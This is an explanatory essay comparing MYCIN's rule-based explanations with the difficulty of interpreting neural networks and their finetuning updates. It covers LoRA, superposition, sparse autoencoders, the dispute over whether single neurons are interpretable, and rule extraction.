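# Why neural networks cannot explain their decisions, and how newly learned weights can be examined before they are reused

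## What it means for a system to explain itself, and what a learned update is

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers in those steps, the weights, determine what the network does. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them little by little until the outputs come close to those in a set of examples. Developers often train a finished network further, to give it a new skill or a different manner. The update is the change this extra training makes to the weights. People publish updates, download them and add them to their own copies of a network.

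Neither the network nor the update contains a statement of what its numbers mean. Printing out every weight would not tell someone why a network rejected a loan application or what a downloaded update will do. Some older artificial intelligence programs did not have this problem, because their builders wrote the knowledge down as rules that both the program and a person could read. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, is a well-documented example.

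### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

Researchers at Stanford University started MYCIN in 1972 to advise doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. It was an expert system, which combined specialists' knowledge, stored as if–then rules, with a general procedure for applying them. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism that had caused an infection, it looked up the rules with conclusions about an organism's identity and took the conditions of each rule as new goals. It repeated this until it reached facts that only the doctor could supply, then printed a question asking for them.

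Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN responds with the rule it is working on, number 37, which in plainer words runs:

> If the organism is gram-negative on a staining test, rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

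The printout separates the three conditions MYCIN has already established from the one still open, which the question is about. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1. *Details of the Consultation System* explains that this number adjusts the strength of an inference.

If the doctor asks WHY a second time, MYCIN moves one step up the chain and explains that it needs the organism's family because rule 3 uses it to work out the organism's identity. Asking HOW moves down the chain. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it cites rule 27. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question where the doctor gave that answer.

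The program produced these explanations by a simple method. It kept a history tree, a record with one node for each goal, listing the rules it had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. It answered WHY by reading up the tree and HOW by reading down it. The rules were built from only 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English without a separate description of it. MYCIN could also use the record to explain why it had not drawn a conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it retrieved the one rule that could have concluded streptococcus and printed the condition that had failed. The rule required a spherical organism, and this one was a rod.

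The facility grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by project members, Edward Shortliffe first added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that an English version would be useful to doctors. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. Some years afterwards, the group surveyed 200 physicians, who considered good explanations the most important requirement for such a program.

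Rule 37 is both the explanation for the question and its cause, which matters for the comparison with neural networks. The English text is a translation of the code that ran, so unless the translation has a bug, it identifies what produced the question. Such an explanation is faithful, whereas a merely plausible one gives a reason that could have produced the result, whether or not it did.

MYCIN's explanations were faithful but incomplete. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Clancey was surprised by how little the explanations could do for a student. For example, one rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. MYCIN could print the rule but contained nothing about the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. It also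 could not justify the order of its questions, which often just reflected the order in which people had entered the rules. Physicians, too, very often could not justify rules they themselves followed. MYCIN therefore sets a fairly modest standard for explanation, a true account of the steps taken, whether or not they were wise, and a neural network does not provide even that account in readable form.

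### Checking a new rule before MYCIN used it

A companion program, TEIRESIAS, handled changes that people proposed to the system's knowledge base, which is closer to a weight update. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) follows one case from start to finish.

MYCIN had listed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely causes of a bloodstream infection. The expert said that *Pseudomonas* should not have been listed and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* should have been. TEIRESIAS used the record of the consultation to trace the mistake. A rule pointing to *Pseudomonas* had succeeded only because MYCIN had failed to identify the organism's family, and MYCIN had no rule that could identify it for this patient. The expert typed one in, which became rule 383: if the infection is a primary bacteremia (a type of bloodstream infection) and the culture came from a normally sterile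 site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae.

Before adding the new rule, rule 383, to the knowledge base, TEIRESIAS compared it with a rule model, a statistical summary that the program compiled from existing rules on the same topic. This model covered six rules that assign an organism to a family, including rule 37, and recorded which conditions tend to occur together. Rules of this sort that mention the infection and the culture site usually also mention the portal of entry, the route by which the organism got into the body, but rule 383 did not. TEIRESIAS displayed the omission and offered to add the missing condition. The expert agreed, and the program added the gut, the route on record for this patient. TEIRESIAS also displayed that such rules usually draw a conclusion about the organism's identity as well, but the expert declined to add one.

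TEIRESIAS then checked the rule for contradictory conditions and prompted the expert to explain why it was needed. It stored the answer with the author's name, the date and the case that had prompted the change. It then added the rule and reran the consultation. The new conclusions no longer included *Pseudomonas*, and they did include the two missing organisms. Anyone reviewing rule 383 later could read the change, compare it with similar rules, look up the reason for it and repeat the test.

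The demonstration was an easier test of the method than ordinary use would be. Davis had created the error by deleting a rule, so a single new rule could repair it. The rule model also relies on existing rules being a good guide to future ones, and Davis acknowledges that where they are not, the program may push the expert in the wrong direction. The rerun covers only one patient, and Davis had considered only briefly how a new rule affects the rest of the knowledge base.

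*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised on cancer treatment. For each decision, the checker made a table of every combination of relevant conditions. It marked rules that contradicted or duplicated one another, rules that only added restrictions to another rule, and combinations that no rule covered. An expert still had to judge which of these were real errors, since some combinations, such as a pregnant man, never occur. This method requires rules with named conditions that each have a limited number of values, so it can't be applied to a neural network's weights, which have no named conditions.

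### What a neural network consists of

The basic element of a neural network is a unit, sometimes called a neuron. It receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results (usually along with an adjustable number called a bias), and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −0.2, and no bias, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. Because the sum is positive, this function leaves it unchanged, and the activation is 0.4.

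Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of an earlier one as its input. The weights of a layer form a table of numbers, a matrix W, with one row for each unit and one column for each input. If x is the list of incoming activations, the layer computes Wx and then applies its simple function. Modern networks add other operations between the layers, but most of their weights are in matrices like W.

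The 0.5 in this example multiplies whatever number arrives from the layer below, and its effect depends on all the weights around it. It differs from the 0.8 in rule 37, which a doctor can disagree with because it belongs to a named conclusion.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit as the next token. To turn logits into probabilities, the program raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If only three tokens were possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation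 for the next one.

Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs the network on a piece of real text, looks at the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a loss, L, which is large when that probability is low. Calculus then gives the gradient: for each weight w, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

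w (new) = w (old) − η × ∂L/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this over an enormous amount of text. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from an AI company, the leading language models have more than a trillion weights and learn from tens of trillions of tokens. Each step leaves new values for the weights, and there is nothing in it that corresponds to the expert's note on why rule 383 was needed.

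### Finetuning and the size of an update

Finetuning is further training of an already trained network on new data or a new task. The network before finetuning is the base model. If W₀ is one of the base model's weight matrices and W is the same matrix after finetuning, the update for that matrix is ΔW = W − W₀. The update for the whole network is the collection of these differences.

In a full finetune every weight can change, so the update has as many numbers as the network has weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated in *LoRA* that each finetuned version of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes, so separate versions for a hundred tasks take up 35 terabytes. Training needs even more memory. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka estimates that a model with 7 billion weights occupies about 14 gigabytes, and that the running averages a common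 training method keeps for every weight add another 56 gigabytes.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is Hu and colleagues' way around this. It leaves W₀ untouched and writes the update as the product of two thin matrices,

ΔW = BA.

A LoRA adapter is a pair of matrices, A and B. For a layer with k inputs and d outputs, A is an r × k matrix and B is a d × r matrix, where r, the rank, is small. With the adapter, the layer computes W₀x + BAx. Each row of A measures how strongly one pattern is present in the incoming activations, and the adapter adds the matching column of B to the output in proportion to that strength. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Gradient descent then adjusts only A and B.

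The saving is easy to calculate. A matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 entries. An adapter of rank 16 for it has 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, which is 128 times fewer. Other ranks follow the same formula:

| Form of the update | Numbers to store | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% |
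| Adapter, rank 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| Full finetune | 16,777,216 | 100% |

Hu and colleagues reduced the GPT-3 file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank-4 adapters on only some of the matrices.

Even a small file can change every weight in the matrix, because the product BA is also a 4096 by 4096 matrix and usually all 16.8 million of its entries are nonzero. The model's owner can permanently add this product to W₀, which is called merging, and the merged network runs exactly as fast as the original. Anyone who has both the base weights and the merged weights can recover ΔW by subtracting the former from the latter.

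Adapters also learn more than one might expect from their size. Thinking Machines compared them with full finetunes over ranks from 1 to 512 and found equal results on small and medium-sized sets of example texts, though adapters fell behind when the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning, where the network gets a reward for a correct answer rather than example text to copy, even a rank-1 adapter matched a full finetune. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information the rewards carry. If each attempt yields one bit, a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each supplies some 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights holds 3 million numbers.

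LoRA and full finetuning can leave very different structures in a model's weights, even when the resulting models perform equally well. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found this in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* by breaking the finetuned weight matrices into their component directions, ordered by strength. A technique for reading LoRA adapters may therefore not work on full finetunes.

Adapters are small files, so they are easy to share. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation*, a 2025 paper, describes a growing number of them on public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. One server can keep many adapters in memory and apply a different one to each request. Adopting someone else's update is now about as simple as typing in rule 383 was, but people can't read the update as they could read the rule.

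### Three requests for an explanation

A request to "explain the network" can mean at least three things. MYCIN and TEIRESIAS help distinguish them because they handled each in a different way.

| Question | In MYCIN and TEIRESIAS | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the system produce this output? | WHY and HOW, read from the record of one consultation | Which parts of this input, and which internal steps, led to this output |
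| How does the system work in general? | Questions with no patient in view, such as how it recognises *Pseudomonas*, answered with the relevant rules and what they have in common | What the network's parts compute across all inputs |
| What did the latest change do? | The new rule with its author, date and reason, and a rerun of the case | How the behaviour and the internal workings differ before and after finetuning |

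Explaining one output and explaining what a learned update changed are separate tasks, though people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. Suppose a hospital finetunes a language model to summarise patients' notes, and one summary leaves out an allergy. A faithful explanation might trace the omission to the allergy's position at the end of a long list. That would not show whether the finetuning contributed, since the base model might have left out the allergy too. Similarly, a reviewer may establish that the update makes summaries shorter in general without finding out why this one omits the allergy.

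A general account of how the network works would help with both problems, but producing one is by far the largest of the three tasks, and each finetune may make parts of it out of date. Asking only what the latest training changed looks more manageable, because a reviewer can set aside whatever the base and finetuned models have in common. But ΔW takes effect only by shifting activations that the base model's weights produce and later layers use, so the meaning of the change depends on a network that nobody can yet fully interpret.

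## Why a trained network's internal workings are hard to read

Some companies keep their networks' weights secret and others publish them. Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 32 billion weights, but access to the weights doesn't make them understandable. If a bank scores loan applications with a secret list of rules, a court can order it to hand over the list, which will contain the reason for a refusal. If the bank uses a neural network instead, an expert working for the court can repeat the calculation exactly, look up any activation, or change a weight and see what happens, but none of this will give the court a reason for the refusal.

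### Where a network keeps what it has learned

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, so that the calculation for "it" can draw on an earlier noun. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on one token at a time and consist of the units, or neurons, described earlier. Both kinds of layer add their results to the residual stream, a running total kept as a list of numbers for each token. The final total determines the logits. Each MLP neuron has a fixed list of output weights, which the network multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the stream.

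A network's knowledge is distributed, meaning that many neurons each hold part of it. Deleting rule 37 from MYCIN would remove one inference and leave the other rules unchanged. By contrast, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a language model get a single fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons. Image models show the same pattern. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations built on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those built on principal components, the directions in which the activations of many neurons vary most.

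Each weight is also used to process every token of every text, whether the text is a French poem or a tax form. Gradient descent adjusted it to lower the loss on each batch of examples, so its final value is a compromise among all of them, and no single example accounts for it.

A network's parts also have no labels. MYCIN's building blocks had English templates, but a neuron has only a position, such as number 2760 in layer 28, and even that is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. People have to supply the labels by watching what a neuron does and guessing at its meaning.

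### Three concepts in two numbers

Many neurons seem to respond to more than one recognisable thing, which makes it hard to guess what they do. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by storing them in overlapping patterns. Transformer Circuits Thread, a journal of research from the AI company Anthropic, describes a small model of the idea in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025):

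h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x lists how strongly each concept is present, W compresses x into a shorter list, h, and the second formula is meant to recover x. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b is a bias, which can be zero in this example.

Suppose a network has two numbers to record whether a text is about French, baseball or chemistry. It can give each topic a direction, 120 degrees apart, with French at (1, 0), baseball at (−0.5, 0.87) and chemistry at (−0.5, −0.87). To store several topics, it adds their directions. To read a topic back, it multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that topic's direction, adds the products and sets a negative result to zero.

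| Topics in the text | Stored numbers | Scores for French, baseball, chemistry | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Baseball | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| French and baseball | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A topic that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. When two occur together, each is recovered at half strength because their directions partly cancel, and all three together cancel completely. This effect, called interference, does little harm as long as the topics rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of concepts. But someone who watched only the first number would see 1 for French and −0.5 for either baseball or chemistry, and could not tell those two apart.

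In a larger network that uses lists of 4,096 numbers, two directions picked at random typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the smaller example. Such a network can therefore fit far more than 4,096 nearly perpendicular directions, though each interferes slightly with the others.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one theory of why they exist. Polysemantic neurons could also arise if a network stored two concepts in two neurons along perpendicular directions that are tilted relative to the neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own. The theory matters in practice because it determines whether it makes sense to study neurons at all.

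### Sparse autoencoders

For several years most researchers assumed that it did not, and they trained a second network to unpack the activations. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x and converts it into a longer list of features f,

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

where training sets the matrix W_enc and the two biases, and g is a function such as ReLU. It then rebuilds x by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature. The training procedure rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many features active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a name, such as "baseball".

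In the toy example, a good autoencoder would turn the two stored numbers back into three features. But if it scored topics as in the table, it would give a text about both French and baseball 0.5 for each topic and rebuild the activation as (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87). The missing half is an error term, a part of the activation that no feature accounts for.

Real autoencoders also leave error terms. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the method's drawbacks, along with splitting and absorption. In splitting, one concept breaks up into several narrower features. In absorption, a general feature does not activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. The paper adds that applying autoencoders throughout a model's training takes extra computing, which is awkward for anyone who wants to examine updates.

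Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at just one layer with an autoencoder's reconstructions usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Papers tended to report the loss on an ordinary scale, which hid how bad this was, because an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Later autoencoders may do better than those of 2024. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that autoencoders, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, so a readable feature is weak evidence on its own.

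Concepts may not correspond to directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector made the model do a different task at each of four strengths. If its direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should have strengthened that concept. In another test, two vectors each made the model do a different task, but their sum made it do an unrelated third task.

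By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on ambitious reverse-engineering and turned to narrower practical problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls this change a strategic pivot.

### Weights that do nothing useful

Even with a perfect list of features, we would still have to explain the connections between them, which superposition also affects. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its residual stream has only 256 numbers, so the directions for the tokens have to overlap, as the three topics did.

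The researchers rewrote the model in terms of virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one readable component on another, for example how much the token "IN" raises the logit of the token "E". Multiplying the matrices between the two components gives its value. For the MLP layer, they used features from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to imitate what a layer does. Written out in full, the 2.9 million weights became about 331 million virtual weights.

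For example, when the model reads the word ACETYLCHOLINE in capitals, it correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight running directly from "IN" to the logits raises the score of a different token, "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It is an interference weight, a side effect of representing thousands of tokens with 256 numbers.

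The correct answer, "E", has no single source either. The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" scores highest overall because all three paths give it a fairly high score, so looking only at the largest scores would be misleading.

Turner and colleagues therefore also scored virtual weights by effectiveness, which is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. The "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

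Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, but still left nearly 100 million of them. The researchers estimated that keeping 90 per cent of the total benefit would take about 2.4 per cent of the virtual weights, or 8 million, which is almost three times the number of weights in the original single-layer model. They suspect that a better choice of components would give a shorter description, but they did not find one.

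### The dispute over single neurons

Studying individual neurons had looked like a dead end in 2023, and Cammarata cites two results from that year. In a small Anthropic model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

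Arora and colleagues were among those who reopened the question. They searched Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour, in this case subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for instance, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb as strongly. They then set the neurons inside the circuit to their average activations instead and checked whether the preference disappeared.

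About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, and the same result took at least as many sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had mostly measured an MLP layer's output, which mixes the contributions of its neurons. Measuring the neurons' activations directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's contribution eliminated the remaining difference in size from the feature circuits.

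Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in October 2026. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Models with trillions of weights gave similar results.

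Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated.

The essay also attributes the jumble in the late layers of InceptionV1, an old image model, to design faults rather than superposition. When Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated things, with one neuron covering many kinds of car.

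The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. Cammarata acknowledges both points. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds more weakly to steam engines and sea voyages in general, and people could disagree about whether these are the same subject.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea in ways that rely less on such judgements. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons, the experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers then traced what drove each neuron and how later parts of the network used its output, and found that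 most neurons had either a single role or one that far outweighed the rest.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Tigges and colleagues found that a second model, given only the description, could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. That test compared real cases with random text, which is easier than telling them from near misses. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions work best where a neuron fires strongly, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

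Shone and Dunlap, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog in November, answered three standard objections by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire:

- To the objection that neurons respond to unrelated things, they reply that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- To the objection that the representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, they reply that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.
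- To the objection that facts are spread over many neurons, they agree, but found that the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by these inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. It makes "John" more likely, which fits both questions because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John.

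These results don't necessarily conflict with the interference weights in the one-layer model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because the stream has more need of compression and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, the neurons could be fairly readable while the connections through the stream remain cluttered.

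The most detailed criticism is about how many neurons a model needs. The sparsity figures in Tigges and colleagues' paper come from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose with size in all four families of dense models, which have no router and use every neuron for every token.

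| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also recounted the model that Goodfire had used. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which is active for every token, out of their test. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8, although ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together.

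None of this tests whether each neuron has only one function. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of the 90 per cent claim, but for now that figure is based on Cammarata's own audits. The critics' count shows that a model can have readable parts and still use more of them per token as it grows.

Another objection is about the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the point of interpreting a network is to anticipate its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and therefore wants the tests repeated on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron's description could be accurate for ordinary web text but wrong for an input that matters to a safety reviewer.

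### From readable neurons to a readable decision

Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has a short, accurate description, the largest Gemma 3 model would still need about 286,000 neurons to produce one token as well as it normally does. Reading their descriptions at one per second would take a person 79 hours. That covers a single token, and a summary of a patient's notes might run to 200.

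A narrower question needs fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced the answer, Austin, to 257 neurons with a sizeable effect. They hand-picked 23 of these whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of a group usually had the effect its name suggests. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named another state's capital. The exception was the "state" group, because changing it did not affect the top answer. In most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

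This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, and that the named neurons help to cause the answer. But it covers fewer than a tenth of the neurons in the circuit, and people chose those neurons partly because they were easy to understand. The connections between neurons also have to be understood. For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between them to reproduce just over 80 per cent of the model's preference for the right verb. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they are working on software to group and describe them.

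MYCIN could justify a question with one rule of four conditions. In a neural network, choices of capitals and verb endings are unusually easy to trace because each decision is a single token with a clear alternative. A summary that leaves out an allergy has no particular wrong word from which to start tracing. Readable neurons may be more useful for finding out what an update changed, since a reviewer can compare a finetuned model with its base neuron by neuron, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) do in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

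### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network to use fewer connections, so there are fewer to trace. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes transformers trained with most weights forced to exactly zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that would leave about 16,800 weights, or roughly four connections for each unit instead of 4,096. With so few connections, the circuits for different tasks are less likely to overlap.

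The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them simple tasks with two possible continuations. They then removed every part of the model that a task did not require, leaving a network small enough for a person to follow connection by connection.

At a given size, the fewer nonzero weights a model has, the easier its circuits are to understand and the worse it predicts text. Using larger models reduces this tradeoff but doesn't remove it. Training a sparse model also doesn't make an existing network readable, so it doesn't directly help people examine an update to an ordinary model. OpenAI's researchers have tried linking a sparse model's internal representations to those of a dense one, so that people could study the sparse model instead.

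Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that circuits from weight-sparse models can be unfaithful to what the model computes, even though they are compact and easy to interpret.

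## Explanations added afterwards, and reasons the model states itself

A neural network keeps no readable record of its reasons, so people rely on two substitutes. Software can calculate an explanation from how the network's outputs depend on its inputs, or a user can ask a language model to state its reasons. Both usually produce an explanation that people can understand, but it may not accurately describe how the network reached its decision.

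### Turning a network into rules

The early attempts tried to give explanations like MYCIN's. In *Connectionist Expert Systems* (1988), Stephen Gallant described an expert system that stored its knowledge in a small trained network instead of handwritten rules. Each input was +1 for true, −1 for false or 0 for unknown. When a user asked for a justification, the program built an if–then rule from the weights.

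Suppose a unit decides whether a patient has a certain disease. Its inputs are fever, cough, rash and vaccination, with weights 5, 3, 2 and −1, and it concludes that the disease is present if the weighted sum is positive. For a patient with a fever and a cough, the program starts with the largest weight in favour. Fever contributes 5, but the other three inputs could subtract up to 6, so fever alone is not enough to ensure a positive sum. Fever and cough together contribute 8, and the remaining two inputs can subtract at most 3. The program can therefore print "if the patient has a fever and a cough, conclude that the disease is present", and this rule holds whatever the other inputs are.

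Such a rule describes the unit accurately, but readers can understand it only because the inputs have names. In a network with several layers, most units take their inputs from other units, and a rule that begins "if unit 7 and unit 12 are active" explains very little.

By the mid-1990s there were enough rule-extraction methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to publish *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules*. They classified the methods partly by how much each one used the network's internal workings. Decompositional methods derive rules for individual units and combine them. Pedagogical methods ignore the weights, feed the network many inputs and learn rules that reproduce its outputs. They also proposed standards for judging the rules, including accuracy on new cases, comprehensibility, and fidelity, which measures how closely the rules reproduce the network's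 outputs.

Some researchers of the period made rules easier to extract from a network by building the network from rules in the first place. They translated existing rules into the network's connections, trained it on examples, and then translated it back into rules. On two real-world problems, the extracted rules behaved much like the trained network and were at least as good as rules that other programs had revised directly. Comparing the rules before and after training would show, in readable form, what training had changed. The method worked because each unit stood for a known condition from the start, which is not true of a modern language model.

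Size is the other obstacle. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have 1,048,576 possible combinations. A single layer in a fairly small language model can have 4,096 inputs, and even if each were only yes or no, the number of combinations would have 1,234 digits. Extraction methods use shortcuts to avoid checking them all, but a complete set of rules for such a layer would still be far too long to read.

### Scoring the parts of one input

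Most later methods explain one output at a time rather than the whole network. Some use a local surrogate model, which is a simple model that approximates the network for inputs close to a particular one. To explain a refused loan, software makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the application, records the network's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more importance to the copies most like the original. The formula might show that, for applications like this one, an extra £1,000 of debt raises the risk score by two points. LIME, published in 2016, is the best-known method of this kind.

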